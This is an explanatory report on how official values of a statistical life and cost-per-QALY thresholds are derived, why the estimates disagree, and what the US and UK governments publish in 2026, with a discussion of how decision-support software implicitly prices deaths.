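# How AI decision-support systems should handle conflicting official prices on human life

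## What it means to put a price on a life

Governments never have enough money to prevent every death. To compare a safer road junction with a cleaner power station or a new cancer drug, many public bodies publish an amount of money for each death prevented or each year of life gained. Courts and insurers also put amounts on deaths, for other reasons, and the amounts vary widely. In 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) counts $14.1 million for each expected death that a regulation prevents, while the body that appraises medicines for the National Health Service in England normally recommends a new drug only if it costs less than about £35,000 per extra year of full health.

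Decision-support systems (software that recommends, ranks or scores options for whoever makes the decision) run into conflicting official prices on life whenever the cheaper option is also the more dangerous one. An AI system that advises a transport agency or a hospital has to use one of the official figures, combine several, or show its user that they differ. The right choice depends partly on what each figure measures, since they do not all measure the same thing.

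### Small risks, many people

The usual figure in safety regulation is the value per statistical life, or VSL. It is the total that a group would pay for small cuts in each member's risk of death that together prevent one expected death. The example in EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a web page of the US Environmental Protection Agency, has 100,000 people in it. Each would pay $100, on average, to lower their own chance of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay 100,000 × $100, or $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die that year. The VSL is therefore $10 million. One person's answer gives the same result:

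VSL = willingness to pay ÷ change in risk = $100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million

*Updating Value per Statistical Life (VSL) Estimates for Inflation* (Robinson, 2021), a technical appendix to the HHS guidelines, warns that people often misread VSL as the amount someone would pay to escape certain death. Nobody in the example has named such an amount or offered $10 million for anything.

The VSL is a rate of exchange between money and small risks, and multiplying it up to a whole life is a bookkeeping convenience. There is therefore a mathematical reason, as well as a moral one, not to read it as the worth of a particular person. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) assumes that willingness to pay rises in proportion to risk, so that someone who would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk would pay $5,000 to remove a risk five times as large. The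 department adds that this assumption fails once the payment becomes a substantial part of a year's income. At the same rate, removing a 1-in-10 risk would cost the person $1 million, which most people do not have.

EPA once proposed a plainer name for the VSL, "value of mortality risk reduction", with amounts stated per one-in-a-million risk. A VSL of $10 million would then be stated as $10 per person for each one-in-a-million reduction in risk. EPA contrasted this wording with a mugger's demand for "your money or your life". The old name has survived largely because the research literature uses it.

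### Statistical and identified lives

When US agencies first assigned a monetary value to preventing deaths, in the 1960s and 1970s, they mostly counted the earnings the person would have lost by dying. That method gives a retired person almost no value, and it ignores what people's lives are worth to themselves. In *The life you save may be your own*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1968) considered the worth of human life too large a question for an economist, so he asked what it is worth to make death a little less frequent, and to whom. His answer to the second part was the people who may die. Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, treats this as the decisive step. Earlier writers had let public officials trade lives against money, and had treated individuals' trades of risk against money only as private decisions. Schelling added up those private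 trades to get the public value.

The essay also contains the best-known illustration of why lives and risks feel so different. In Schelling's example, a six-year-old girl needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will prolong her life until Christmas, and strangers send many small donations to help her. If the same strangers are told that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts will get slightly worse and a few more patients will die, hardly any of them will give money. The girl is an identified life, while the hospital patients are statistical lives, real people whose names nobody can know in advance.

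The reason the girl attracts more help is disputed. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* discusses Karen Jenni and George Loewenstein's suggestion that people respond to how concentrated a risk is. People worry more about a vaccine whose side effects threaten a tenth of the population than about one that threatens everybody, even when about a thousand people will die in either case. An identified victim is the extreme case, a group of one in which everybody dies without help. Whatever the explanation, agencies derive their VSLs from small risks spread over many people. A system that applies a VSL to an identified patient uses the figure for a purpose that its publishers expressly disclaim.

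### From a life to a year of life

Preventing a death at 30 normally adds more years than preventing one at 85, and much of medicine improves health without preventing any death. Analysts therefore use two smaller units. The value per statistical life year (VSLY) is the money value of one expected year of life gained. The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year of life weighted by health, where 1 is full health and 0 is death. Two years at a weight of 0.5 make one QALY.

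The weights come from questionnaires. NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which appraises medicines for the health service in England, prefers one called EQ-5D. Patients rate themselves on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A formula then turns each pattern of answers into a single number, based on how bad members of the public judge each state to be. Those judgments vary by country, so the same answers can produce different weights in France and Canada.

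A QALY by itself carries no price. HHS derives one from its VSL, and Kearsley (2026), in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, gives the working:

1. Start with the central VSL for 2026, $14.1 million.
2. Take a person aged 40, the average age in the studies behind the VSL. US life tables give that person 40.7 more years on average.
3. Discount the later years, so that a year of life further off counts for less than a year now. At 3% a year, a year of life 24 years ahead counts about half. The 40.7 years shrink to 23.1.
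4. Divide. $14.1 million ÷ 23.1 is about $611,000, the VSLY. (The rounded inputs give $610,000; HHS works from unrounded ones.)
5. For the QALY, weight each future year by the average health of Americans at that age before discounting. This leaves 19.5 discounted QALYs, and the same division gives $726,000 per QALY.

The price per QALY is higher than the price per year because step 5 spreads the same $14.1 million over fewer units. The discount rate works in the same direction, which can look backwards at first. HHS also publishes results at 7%:

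| Discount rate | Discounted life years at age 40 | Value per life year | Discounted QALYs at age 40 | Value per QALY |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 23.1 | $611,000 | 19.5 | $726,000 |
| 7% | 13.7 | $1,030,000 | 11.7 | $1,205,000 |

A technical choice about discounting raises the price of a QALY by two thirds, even though nobody has changed their view of what life is worth.

The conversion also assumes that the VSL is just the sum of the values of a person's remaining years, each worth the same once weighted and discounted. Robinson calls this a simplification. HHS uses the price per QALY mainly for non-fatal illness, and as a check on the results when a rule largely affects the very young or the very old. For a person with ten years left, for example, $611,000 a year comes to at most about $6.1 million, less than half of the VSL. In 2003 EPA tried using a lower VSL for older people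 on roughly this reasoning, but public and congressional anger over the "senior death discount" forced it to retreat.

### What a health service will pay

A cost-effectiveness threshold is the highest cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) at which a health payer will normally fund a treatment. The British government sets the standard threshold for medicines in England, and NICE now applies a range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY gained. For ultra-rare diseases, the range is £100,000 to £300,000. Until April 2026, the standard range was £20,000 to £30,000. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) describes how NICE's committees used that earlier range. They compared each drug with existing care, dividing its extra cost by the extra QALYs it provided. If the result was below the range, they considered the drug good value. Within the range, they also weighed factors such as uncertainty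 and innovation, and above it, they did not consider the drug cost-effective.

A drug that costs £12,800 more per patient than current treatment and adds 0.4 of a QALY costs £32,000 per QALY gained. On the same evidence, it would be too expensive in March 2026 but within the range in May.

Unlike a VSL, a threshold limits what a health service will spend. A service that buys one drug has less to spend on nurses or hip replacements, and the health those would have produced is the drug's opportunity cost. HHS's $726,000, by contrast, is based on what individuals would pay for their own safety. Both the threshold and the HHS figure are amounts "per QALY", so software that reads only the unit will treat them as competing estimates of the same quantity.

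### Before the event and after it

All the figures so far apply to decisions made before anyone has died. Compensation is paid after a death, to the survivors of an identified person. Courts typically base the award on lost earnings and medical bills, and may add an amount for pain and suffering. The total is usually far below a VSL.

Confusing the two has had large consequences. The economist Kip Viscusi describes one case in *W. Kip Viscusi on how the US government assigns monetary value*, an interview with Merrefield. Until about 1980, US agencies valued a prevented death at roughly what a wrongful-death case paid out, a few hundred thousand dollars, and called this the "cost of death". The Occupational Safety and Health Administration used this figure, which was meant for compensating families, to assess a rule on hazardous chemicals at work. Estimated costs exceeded benefits, and the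 White House budget office rejected the rule. Viscusi, whom the government brought in to settle the dispute, replaced the cost of death with a VSL of three to four million dollars. The number of expected deaths stayed the same, but the estimated benefits rose tenfold and exceeded the costs. The White House approved the rule the day after the analysis arrived.

### Prices that nobody typed in

Many decisions put an implicit price on life. Unlike an official figure, this price is unstated, but an observer can calculate it from the choice itself as an amount per death prevented or life year gained. When US states raised their speed limits to 65 miles an hour, drivers saved time and more people died. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004), in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, valued the time saved at the average wage and found that the states had accepted about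 $1.54 million in savings (1997 dollars) for each additional death, a figure no legislature had to vote on.

An implicit price is usually a limit on what the decision-maker thinks a life is worth, and need not be a good estimate. The states took the $1.54 million, so on this reasoning it is an upper limit on how much they valued preventing a death. A decision to buy safety gives a lower limit. Banzhaf recounts how Jack Carlson, a student of Schelling's and a former fighter pilot, calculated the minimum value the US Air Force had placed on a pilot's life when it paid for an ejection system in its B-58 bomber. The design alone would cost $80 million, and Carlson assumed that the system would save one to three lives a year. He concluded that the minimum was between $1.17 million and $9.0 million, depending on the assumptions.

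The problem had already arisen in decision-support software by then. In 1949 the Air Force asked the RAND Corporation, a research institute it funded, to plan a first strike on the Soviet Union. RAND's analysts ran more than 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers through their equations. There seemed to be no way to quantify the lives of the aircrews, so the analysts gave them no weight, which in effect priced them at zero. The winning plan used large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, many of them decoys, and accepted heavy losses. The generals, many of them former pilots, were furious about the losses and about other parts of the analysis, including the assumption that the planes could use only North American bases.

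RAND's economists then considered listing the efficient combinations of dollars and lives and letting the Air Force choose among them. Six of them wrote in 1951 that "any such selection implies a definite exchange ratio between lives and dollars".

Suppose a scoring tool compares two plans for a road network. Plan A costs $40 million and leaves six expected deaths; plan B costs $60 million and leaves two. Plan B therefore prevents four more deaths for an extra $20 million, or $5 million each. Ranking plan A first implies that preventing a death is worth less than $5 million, and ranking plan B first implies that it is worth more. That $5 million is the switching value, the price on a life at which the recommended plan changes.

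The designer may never have considered a dollar value per death. Perhaps the settings screen had fields only for the importance of cost (set to 70%) and safety (30%), and the tool scored cost from 0 to 100 as it rose from $0 to $100 million and deaths from 0 to 100 as they rose from zero to ten. One death then adds 10 × 0.3 = 3 penalty points and each million dollars adds 0.7, so the tool treats a death as equal to about $4.3 million. It therefore recommends A, though it would recommend B if it used HHS's $14.1 million.

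A tool that ranks options by trading cost against deaths puts an implicit price on life, even if nobody enters an official figure. If one plan is both cheaper and safer, any positive price gives the same ranking. A tool that only displays costs and deaths side by side leaves the pricing to whoever chooses. A rule of always minimising deaths, whatever the cost, amounts to an unlimited price.

There are three answers to which price the tool should use when official bodies disagree. The first is to use the local figure, which is the official one for the body and decision the tool is serving. The second is to harmonise the figures, so that the same reduction in risk has the same value whichever agency or country is deciding. The third is to calculate the result under each relevant figure and show the user where the recommendation changes.

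## Why research gives a range and not one number

Official figures for the VSL differ partly because the studies behind them have different results. Most of these studies either compare pay in more and less dangerous jobs or ask people in surveys what they would pay to be safer. Credible studies of both kinds have produced values from under $4 million to well over $12 million for working-age Americans, and a recent study of older people produced a value near $1 million.

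### From a wage to a VSL

Wage studies start from the idea that employers have to pay extra to fill dangerous jobs. If roofers earn slightly more than equally skilled people in safer work, the difference shows how much money it takes to get someone to accept the added risk. To isolate it, economists run a regression, which estimates how pay varies with risk among workers who are alike in other recorded ways:

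ln(wage) = a + b × (characteristics of worker and job) + c × (risk of death) + error

Because the wage enters as a logarithm, c measures a proportional change in pay. A value of 0.002 means about 0.2% more pay for each extra unit of risk.

In a recent study of this kind, *Employer Monopsony Power Does Not Reduce the Value of a Statistical Life*, Cramer, Kniesner and Viscusi (2025) took wages, education, experience, union coverage, state and other details from about 1.33 million survey records of full-time US workers between 2011 and 2021. They measured risk using the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, a government count of deaths from injuries at work. They sorted the deaths into cells, each combining one of 103 industries with one of ten broad occupation groups. For each cell, they divided three years of deaths by the hours worked and assigned the resulting risk to every worker in it.

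One extra death a year per 100,000 full-time workers went with 0.229% more pay. The average wage was $29.35 an hour, so:

VSL = 0.00229 × $29.35 × 2,000 hours × 100,000 workers ≈ $13.4 million

That comes to about $134 a year for each worker who bears the extra risk.

The 95% confidence interval runs from $9.1 million to $17.8 million, which is wide for a sample of more than a million, because fatal risk has only a small effect on wages. About 3.5 in 100,000 US workers die of injuries at work each year, so the whole premium for that risk in an average job would be roughly 0.8% of pay, and many other factors affect wages more.

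Hammitt and Tunçel (2023), in *Monetary values of increasing life expectancy*, explain how to infer from this result what workers think their safety is worth. Someone who stays in a job has passed over riskier jobs that pay more and safer jobs that pay less, so their own VSL must lie between the rates at which those jobs trade extra pay for extra risk. This inference holds only if the worker knows the risks and could actually have had the other jobs.

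### What goes wrong in wage studies

The risk measure is crude because it averages across groups of workers, which hides the difference between a careful employer and a careless one. Random error of this kind normally pulls the estimated wage premium towards zero. Estimates also depend on the source of the risk data. Banzhaf (2022), in *The Value of Statistical Life*, describes a review by Mrozek and Taylor that gave $3.7 million with data from one federal agency and $6.5 million with data from another (both in 2019 dollars).

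Counts of fatal injuries also leave out disease. Roughly 5,000 Americans a year die of injuries at work, while a credible estimate of deaths from occupational disease is 26,000 to 72,000. Nobody knows how those deaths are spread across industries. If they followed the same pattern as injuries and were ten times as numerous, workers would be getting the same wage premium for about ten times the risk, and the true VSL would be around a tenth of the estimate. If they were concentrated in jobs with few fatal injuries, the estimated premium could have the wrong sign. The type of fatal injury may also matter. *Valuing Risk Reductions*, a 2011 wage study, rejects pooling the risk of being murdered at work with the risk of dying from other causes.

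Missing variables bias the estimate in both directions. More productive people tend to get jobs that are both safer and better paid, which hides part of any premium for risk. Some industries pay well for reasons unrelated to danger, such as market power or strong unions, and if they are also dangerous, the regression attributes the high pay to the risk. Bender and Mridha found in *The Effect of Local Area Unemployment on Compensating Wage Differentials* that local unemployment biases estimated premiums for injury risk downward, sometimes by a lot, since workers who fear losing their job can't hold out for extra pay.

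People who mind danger less are more likely to take dangerous jobs, so the wage premium for those jobs may be a poor guide to how everyone else values safety. Some researchers follow the same workers as they change jobs. This removes the effect of fixed differences between people but leaves a much smaller sample, just over 2,000 workers in one study.

### Asking people directly

Surveys can value risk without using labour market data. In a contingent valuation study, researchers describe one risk reduction and ask what the respondent would pay for it. In a choice experiment, respondents choose repeatedly between options that differ in risk and cost, and researchers use those choices to estimate how much money people would trade for a given change in risk. For example, Cameron and DeShazo (2013), in *Demand for Health Risk Reductions*, had a representative US sample choose between costly programmes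 to reduce health risks and no programme. They could then value years of illness separately from years of life lost, which isn't possible with wage data on sudden accidents. Researchers can also survey retired people, or ask parents about risks to their children.

One weakness of surveys is that respondents don't actually pay anything. Another is that the result can depend on the size of the risk reduction they are asked about. Suppose someone would pay $100 for a risk reduction of 1 in 100,000, but also $100 for a reduction of 2 in 100,000. The VSL is $10 million by the first answer and $5 million by the second. Good surveys therefore check whether stated amounts rise with the size of the risk reduction, ideally in proportion.

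Hammitt and Tunçel surveyed about 1,000 US residents aged 20 to 69, asking what they would pay for gains in life expectancy of roughly 7 to 28 days. The gains came from lowering the risk of death in the next decade only, by the same amount in every decade, or by the same percentage in every decade. Stated payments rose significantly with the days gained, and 88% of respondents ranked the three patterns consistently. Estimates of how much more people would pay for one pattern than another were too imprecise to conclude much from. The average value per life year was about $500,000, not far from the $611,000 that HHS derives from its VSL.

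Other comparisons show less agreement. In a 2006 review by Kochi and colleagues, which Banzhaf reanalyses, surveys gave an average of $2.8 million and wage studies $9.6 million, in the original paper's dollars. Surveys generally produce higher values still when they ask what people would accept to forgo a risk reduction instead of what they would pay for it. Hammitt and Tunçel say researchers do not understand the reasons for this well.

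### Adding the studies up

*Valuing Reductions in Fatal Illness Risks* (Hammitt and Robinson, 2016) used nine US studies that met its quality criteria, six of wages and three surveys. Few studies of illness met the criteria, and those that did gave values similar to those from studies of injuries. The resulting range was $4.2 million to $13.7 million, with a midpoint of $9.0 million, in 2013 dollars. HHS still builds on this range. It has raised its central figure to $14.1 million by adjusting for inflation and income growth, but the underlying studies date from 2001 to 2013.

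Other reviewers pool every study they can find, which exposes them to publication bias. An imprecise study reaches statistical significance only if its estimate is large. With a standard error of $4 million, the estimate must be about $8 million, whereas with a standard error of $1 million it need only be about $2 million. If insignificant results go unpublished, the imprecise studies that are published will have large estimates on average, and a simple mean of published estimates will be too high.

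In his 2018 review, Viscusi used this pattern to correct for the bias. He regressed each of 818 estimates from 42 US labour-market studies on its standard error and features of the study's design, then predicted the value for a hypothetical study with a standard error of zero. The effect can be large. Cramer and colleagues cite a mean of $12.7 million (2022 dollars) for authors' preferred estimates in studies that use the fatal-injury census. Viscusi's corrected value for such estimates is $3.9 million to $4.7 million in 2019 dollars, or at most about $5.4 million in 2022 dollars, so authors' preferred estimates seem to be a rather selected group.

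Even the corrected value depends on how the estimates are analyzed. When Viscusi used all 818 estimates, his corrected value was $6.7 million, and it rose to $12.3 million when he predicted what each study would have found with the best methods. He reached all of these figures carefully, using the same collection of studies.

Banzhaf took the disagreement among reviews as his data. His main model covers these five, with values in 2019 dollars before any adjustment for income growth:

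| Review | Evidence | Central values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mrozek and Taylor (2002) | 91 estimates from wage studies | $3.7 million or $6.5 million |
| Viscusi and Aldy (2003) | 45 US estimates | $9.1 million |
| Kochi and colleagues (2006) | 45 wage studies and surveys | $5.3 million or $5.8 million |
| Hammitt and Robinson (2016) | 6 wage studies, 3 surveys | $8.9 million |
| Viscusi (2018) | 818 estimates from 42 wage studies | $3.9 million to $12.3 million |

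The values for Kochi and colleagues include a correction. They had excluded studies with negative estimates of the value of a statistical life, on the ground that nobody's life has negative value. But random error can produce a negative estimate, and excluding estimates that are too low by chance while keeping those that are too high raises the average. Restoring the negative estimates lowered the average by 24%.

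Banzhaf gave each review a weight, doubling the weight of the most recent. A computer then picked a model at random, in proportion to its weight, and drew a value from that model's distribution, repeating this many times. After an adjustment for income growth, the mean was $8.0 million, with a 90% interval of $2.4 million to $14.0 million. Banzhaf says the weights are his own judgement. Using equal weights and adding EPA's and the Department of Transportation's reviews raises the mean to $8.9 million. US agencies' central values at the time were around $11 million in the same dollars, inside the interval but above its centre.

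### After 65

Wage studies provide little evidence about retired people, who gain many of the life years added by cleaner air or better medicine. Ketcham, Kuminoff and Saha (2024), in *The Value of Statistical Life for Seniors*, looked at medical spending instead. They linked survey answers from 22,206 Americans aged 67 and over to records, including dates of death, from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people.

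Sick people spend more on care and die sooner, which makes it hard to measure how spending affects survival. Even with recorded health held constant, an extra $1,000 of care went with a slightly higher chance of dying the next year. The researchers therefore compared regions, because similar patients receive more treatment in some than in others. They used the records of 484,000 older people who had moved once between regions to estimate how much each region's supply of medical care raised spending, and relied only on that part of the variation in spending. By this method, an extra $1,000 of care lowered the chance of death in the next year by 0.189 percentage points.

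The value of a statistical life (VSL) then follows from what the patient pays. If $10,000 of care cuts the risk of death by 1 in 1,000, preventing one death costs $10 million, but patients who pay a quarter of the bill pay only $2.5 million per death prevented. The argument is that if these patients could buy more care but don't, they must value the risk reduction at no more than that. The mean VSL was $930,000 at age 67, $324,000 at 77 and $123,000 at 87. At 67, it was just under $2 million for people in excellent health and about a twentieth of that for people in poor health.

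Ketcham and colleagues attribute the gap between their estimates and those from wage studies mainly to age and health, since even their youngest subjects are more than 25 years older than the average worker. Those differences can't explain all of it. Their estimates imply about $70,000 per life year in the late 60s, against HHS's $611,000. The HHS VSL is about 15 times theirs, and having fewer years left accounts for less than a factor of two of that difference. Wage data also show the VSL falling late in working life, but only from $10.6 million at age 46 to $6.9 million at 62, according to Aldy and Viscusi, whom Banzhaf cites. Five more years of ageing is very unlikely to cut the VSL by a further factor of seven.

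Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the method's assumption that patients know how much an extra $1,000 of care lowers their risk of dying. Patients who underestimate the benefit will appear to place a low value on their lives. The researchers tested for confusion, and their results moved by 12% or less, but the test covered things like knowledge of Medicare's drug plans and help with managing money, not beliefs about survival. The estimate is also imprecise. The standard error on the 0.189 is 0.091, and the upper confidence limit for the VSL of people in their late 60s is about $5 million. That is still well below the $10 million to $15 million usual in wage studies, so the finding that older people's measured VSL is lower looks fairly secure, though the $1 million figure does not.

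### Do dangerous jobs pay more at all?

The economist Peter Dorman has argued since the 1990s that employers often don't pay workers extra for dangerous jobs. Dorman and Hagstrom (1998), in *Wage Compensation for Dangerous Work Revisited*, reran the standard regression on 1982 data and added characteristics of each worker's industry. The pay premium for risk largely disappeared except among union members, and non-union workers in dangerous jobs seemed, if anything, to earn less. *Risk without reward* (Dorman and Boden, 2021), a report for the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, argues that there are good and bad jobs for people with the same skills, and that the bad ones are both poorly paid and dangerous. It also points out that economists have searched for pay premiums for many other unpleasant features of work, with little success.

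The critics' strongest evidence comes from Viscusi, who supports wage-based estimates. In one of his studies, the risk premium for Black workers, as a percentage of pay, was just under 60% of that for white workers. In another, Mexican immigrants had a negative premium. Taken literally, this would mean they accept lower pay in exchange for a higher risk of death. It is much more plausible that they have few other jobs to choose from, but if so, a positive premium may not be a pure measure of preference either.

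Defenders of wage studies reply that the data and designs have improved. *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks* (Kniesner and Viscusi, 2022) calls the wage premium the most enduring measure of how people make decisions about their own safety. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reduction Benefits of Federal Regulations* (Aldy and Viscusi, 2025) recommends labour-market studies with the most reliable fatality data, particularly for sudden injuries, and says surveys may help with cancer and other long illnesses. Newer studies also use events that change risk more or less at random, such as safety inspections. In January 2026 the statistician Andrew Gelman sided with Dorman in a blog post, *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head*. Some readers objected that this newer work does show a premium, though one of them agreed that the regressions of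 the 1990s could not have answered the question.

Cramer and colleagues tested the bargaining-power objection directly. If employers' power wiped out compensation for risk, the premium should be smallest where few firms are hiring. Instead, they found a VSL of $28.1 million in highly concentrated labour markets and $8.3 million elsewhere, even though wages were lower in the concentrated ones. This counts against a simple version of Dorman's argument. It also creates a problem for the standard reading, because workers in towns with few employers surely don't value their lives three times as much as other people do. The regression seems to measure the local price of a safer job, which depends on the market as well as on the worker.

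US employers probably do pay a premium for risk on average. Dorman's critique casts more doubt on whether this premium measures what workers think their safety is worth. It doesn't provide a better number or show whether the official ones are too high or too low, because missing industry variables would raise them while workers' lack of alternatives would lower them.

### Error, method and people

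By a rough calculation from Banzhaf's published inputs, about 62% of the variance in his combined distribution, before the income adjustment, comes from differences between the central values of the ten models he drew on. The other 38% comes from the spread within each model. The 62% mostly reflects choices of method, namely which studies to include, which risk data to trust, and how to correct for publication bias. The 38% includes ordinary sampling error, but also some differences between studies that the reviewers had already included. Statistical error therefore accounts for perhaps a third of the disagreement, and bigger samples alone would not remove the rest.

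Real differences between people come largely on top of this, since Banzhaf was estimating a value for average Americans. By Aldy and Viscusi's estimates the VSL more than doubles between the ages of 18 and 46. Many economists now assume that it rises in proportion to income, so that a group with twice the income has twice the VSL. Among older people the differences by health are larger still. How large the true difference between old and young is remains uncertain, because the low values for older people come from medical spending and the high values for workers come from wages. (Whether a government should act on any of these differences is a separate question.)

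For a decision-support system, the width of the range matters only when the range includes the switching value. In the previous section's example, the better road plan changes at $5 million per death prevented. If that figure is in 2019 dollars, a little under a quarter of Banzhaf's distribution lies below it, where the cheaper plan is better. A tool that held only HHS's central figure would recommend the safer plan, probably rightly, but would not show its user how much doubt the research leaves.

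## What governments publish in 2026

The American and British governments each use several prices on life. Each US agency chooses its own value of a statistical life (VSL), within guidance from the White House budget office. In Britain, the Treasury, the medicines appraiser and the transport department use different amounts.

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), updated in March 2026, gives a figure of $14.2 million. Kearsley gives $14.1 million for HHS. EPA recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars and leaves its analysts to update it. The British figures are harder to find because the UK government's *The Green Book (2026)*, the manual that departments must follow when they appraise spending, gives no amount for a death or a QALY. It refers readers to separate health guidance for the QALY, and to the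 Department for Transport's *TAG data book* (2018), a spreadsheet last updated in November 2026, for deaths prevented.

| Body | Figure | Price year | Unit | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | 2025 | Death prevented | Transport rules and investments |
| HHS | $14.1 million (range $6.6 million to $21.5 million) | 2025 | Death prevented in 2026 | Health regulations |
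| EPA | $7.4 million (about $12 million today) | 2006 | Death prevented | Environmental rules, but not for fine particles or ozone since January 2026 |
| UK Department for Transport | About £2 million | Recent years | Death prevented | Transport schemes and other public safety |
| UK Treasury and health department | £70,000 | 2020/21 | QALY | Comparing policy options |
| NICE | £25,000 to £35,000 | Cash limit, from April 2026 | QALY | New medicines |
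| University researchers (not an official figure) | About £13,000 | 2008/09 spending | QALY | Estimating the health the NHS gives up when money goes elsewhere |

### Two agencies agree and a third lags behind

HHS's figure of $14.1 million applies to deaths prevented in 2026 and includes a year of expected growth in earnings. HHS's figure for 2025, the base year that the transport department uses, is $14.0 million, so the two agencies' figures differ by about 1%.

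Agencies used to disagree much more. In 2009 the transport department used a VSL of $6.0 million and EPA used nearly $7.9 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, and other agencies tended to borrow one figure or the other. In a January 2010 railway rule, the Federal Railroad Administration, part of the transport department, valued the deaths that automatic train control would prevent over 20 years at $175 million to $269 million. Using EPA's figure would have raised that to about $230 million to $354 million. Congress had already ordered railways to install the equipment, so the difference did not change the outcome. In some other rules of the period, the choice of VSL did affect whether benefits exceeded costs.

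The transport and health departments' figures match in 2026 mainly because the two agencies started from similar values and made similar adjustments; new evidence played a smaller part. The transport department overhauled its method in 2013 and arrived at $9.2 million for that year, close to HHS's starting figure of $9.0 million. Both agencies have since raised their figures by roughly 55% for inflation and growth in real incomes. The figures would therefore stay close whether or not $14 million is right. HHS's own range is about 75 times as wide as the gap between the two figures.

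EPA's figure, meanwhile, has gone from being the higher one to the lower one. Consumer prices rose by about 60% between 2006 and 2025, so its $7.4 million is now roughly $11.8 million. Milford's *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations* gives $12 million for the agency's recent rules. The figure comes from 26 studies that EPA reviewed for a 1997 report to Congress, 21 of them about wages and five of them surveys. In 2004, EPA's air office began using a figure about 11% lower, taken from three newer reviews, but the agency neither changed its official guidance nor sent the new figure to outside scientists for review, so it had two figures for some years. It later returned to the older value, and it has been preparing new guidance since its Science Advisory Board commented on a draft approach in 2011.

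Software or a person copying $7.4 million from EPA's web page and ignoring the price year would undervalue each death prevented by more than a third.

### What the White House guidance allows

Circular A-4, guidance on regulatory analysis that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in 2003, lets each agency choose its own VSL, provided the agency explains its method and applies it as consistently as is feasible. The circular tells agencies to put money values on benefits whenever possible and notes that most studies at the time gave VSLs between $1 million and $10 million. It also rules out applying a VSL to an identifiable person.

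HHS uses the 2003 version of OMB's Circular A-4, including its discount rates of 3% and 7%. Under President Biden, OMB told agencies to use 2%, so even the government-wide part of the guidance changes with the administration.

The circular is stricter about age. In a 2003 analysis of a clean air plan, EPA valued older people at $2.3 million and younger people at $3.7 million. This "senior death discount" lowered the plan's estimated benefits by more than $13 billion a year. Circular A-4 then told agencies not to adjust a VSL for age, and Congress barred spending on analyses that did. The circular lets agencies present life-year values alongside the VSL, with a larger value per year for older people, but it doesn't give an amount. Even with a larger yearly value, an older person's total can still be lower. In an example from the Congressional Research Service, someone with 15 years left is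 valued at $6 million, at $400,000 a year, while someone with 40 years left is valued at $8 million, at $200,000 a year.

### EPA stops pricing deaths from soot and ozone

EPA made a change on 12 January 2026 that matters more than a $2 million difference between agencies. That day it released final emission limits for new gas turbines, which power stations and data centres use, with an economic analysis that put no money value on better health. The agency said it would stop pricing the benefits of cutting ozone and fine particles (those under 2.5 micrometres across, often called soot). Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) point out in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that deaths avoided by reducing these two pollutants have made up most of the estimated benefits of all federal regulation for decades.

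EPA's older method had three steps, which Milford sets out:

1. Model how far a rule would lower people's exposure to the pollutant.
2. Use large health studies to estimate how many deaths and illnesses the lower exposure would prevent.
3. Multiply the deaths by the VSL and add the costs of the illnesses.

For smaller rules, EPA simplified the calculation by multiplying the tons of pollution avoided by an average benefit per ton, as it did in 2024 when it first proposed new turbine limits. For deaths from fine particles, it relied on two studies, one of 1.6 million adults and one of 68.5 million people on Medicare. The two gave different risk estimates, and EPA published a low and a high result. The high result was $670 million in long-term benefits, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. EPA didn't produce a comparable estimate for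 the final limits, but it would presumably be smaller because those limits are weaker than the proposed ones.

EPA's reason is that the old practice gave the public "a false sense of precision" that the science could not support. It questions assumptions throughout the calculation, from where future turbines will stand to how much a prevented death is worth. The benefit-per-ton shortcut is the easiest part to criticize, because it assumes that new turbines will go where existing ones are. EPA also objects to counting any benefit from making air cleaner than the national standard already requires, and to crediting a rule with reductions in pollutants that the rule doesn't target.

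Hubbell and Krupnick answer that EPA has published uncertainty ranges alongside its central estimates for decades, as Circular A-4 calls for. On low concentrations, they cite expert panels that found no safe threshold for fine particles. They also point out that the new analysis gives industry's costs in dollars but not the benefits, and has only six lines on how uncertain those costs are. Hubbell isn't neutral, having led the team that built EPA's benefits software, but the point about costs is hard to refute. If uncertainty is a reason to leave out benefits, it is also a reason to leave out costs, and even a wide range of benefits would be more informative than no estimate.

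EPA's turbine analysis still estimates how many turbines the rule will affect and how many tons of nitrogen oxides it will keep out of the air, between 15 and 296 tons in 2032. It also describes the illnesses that the pollution causes and puts the cost to industry at roughly $22.6 million a year, according to Health Policy Watch's *Monetary cost of air pollution's health impacts dropped from EPA assessments*. An EPA spokeswoman told NPR, in a story carried by GBH, that the agency was still considering health and had only stopped assigning a dollar value to it.

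Critics say this amounts to a price of zero, as a *New York Times* headline put it. In *Lawsuit Challenges New EPA Air Pollution Standards that Discount Human Life*, an attorney at NRDC accused the agency of trying to erase the human cost of pollution "with zeros on a spreadsheet". The law firm Arnold & Porter disagrees. *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains that the Clean Air Act requires EPA to base turbine limits on what the best proven technology can achieve, taking its cost into account, and not on weighing costs against the value of lives. The dollar comparison belongs to a separate analysis that presidents have required since 1981, so no price on life was used to set the limits.

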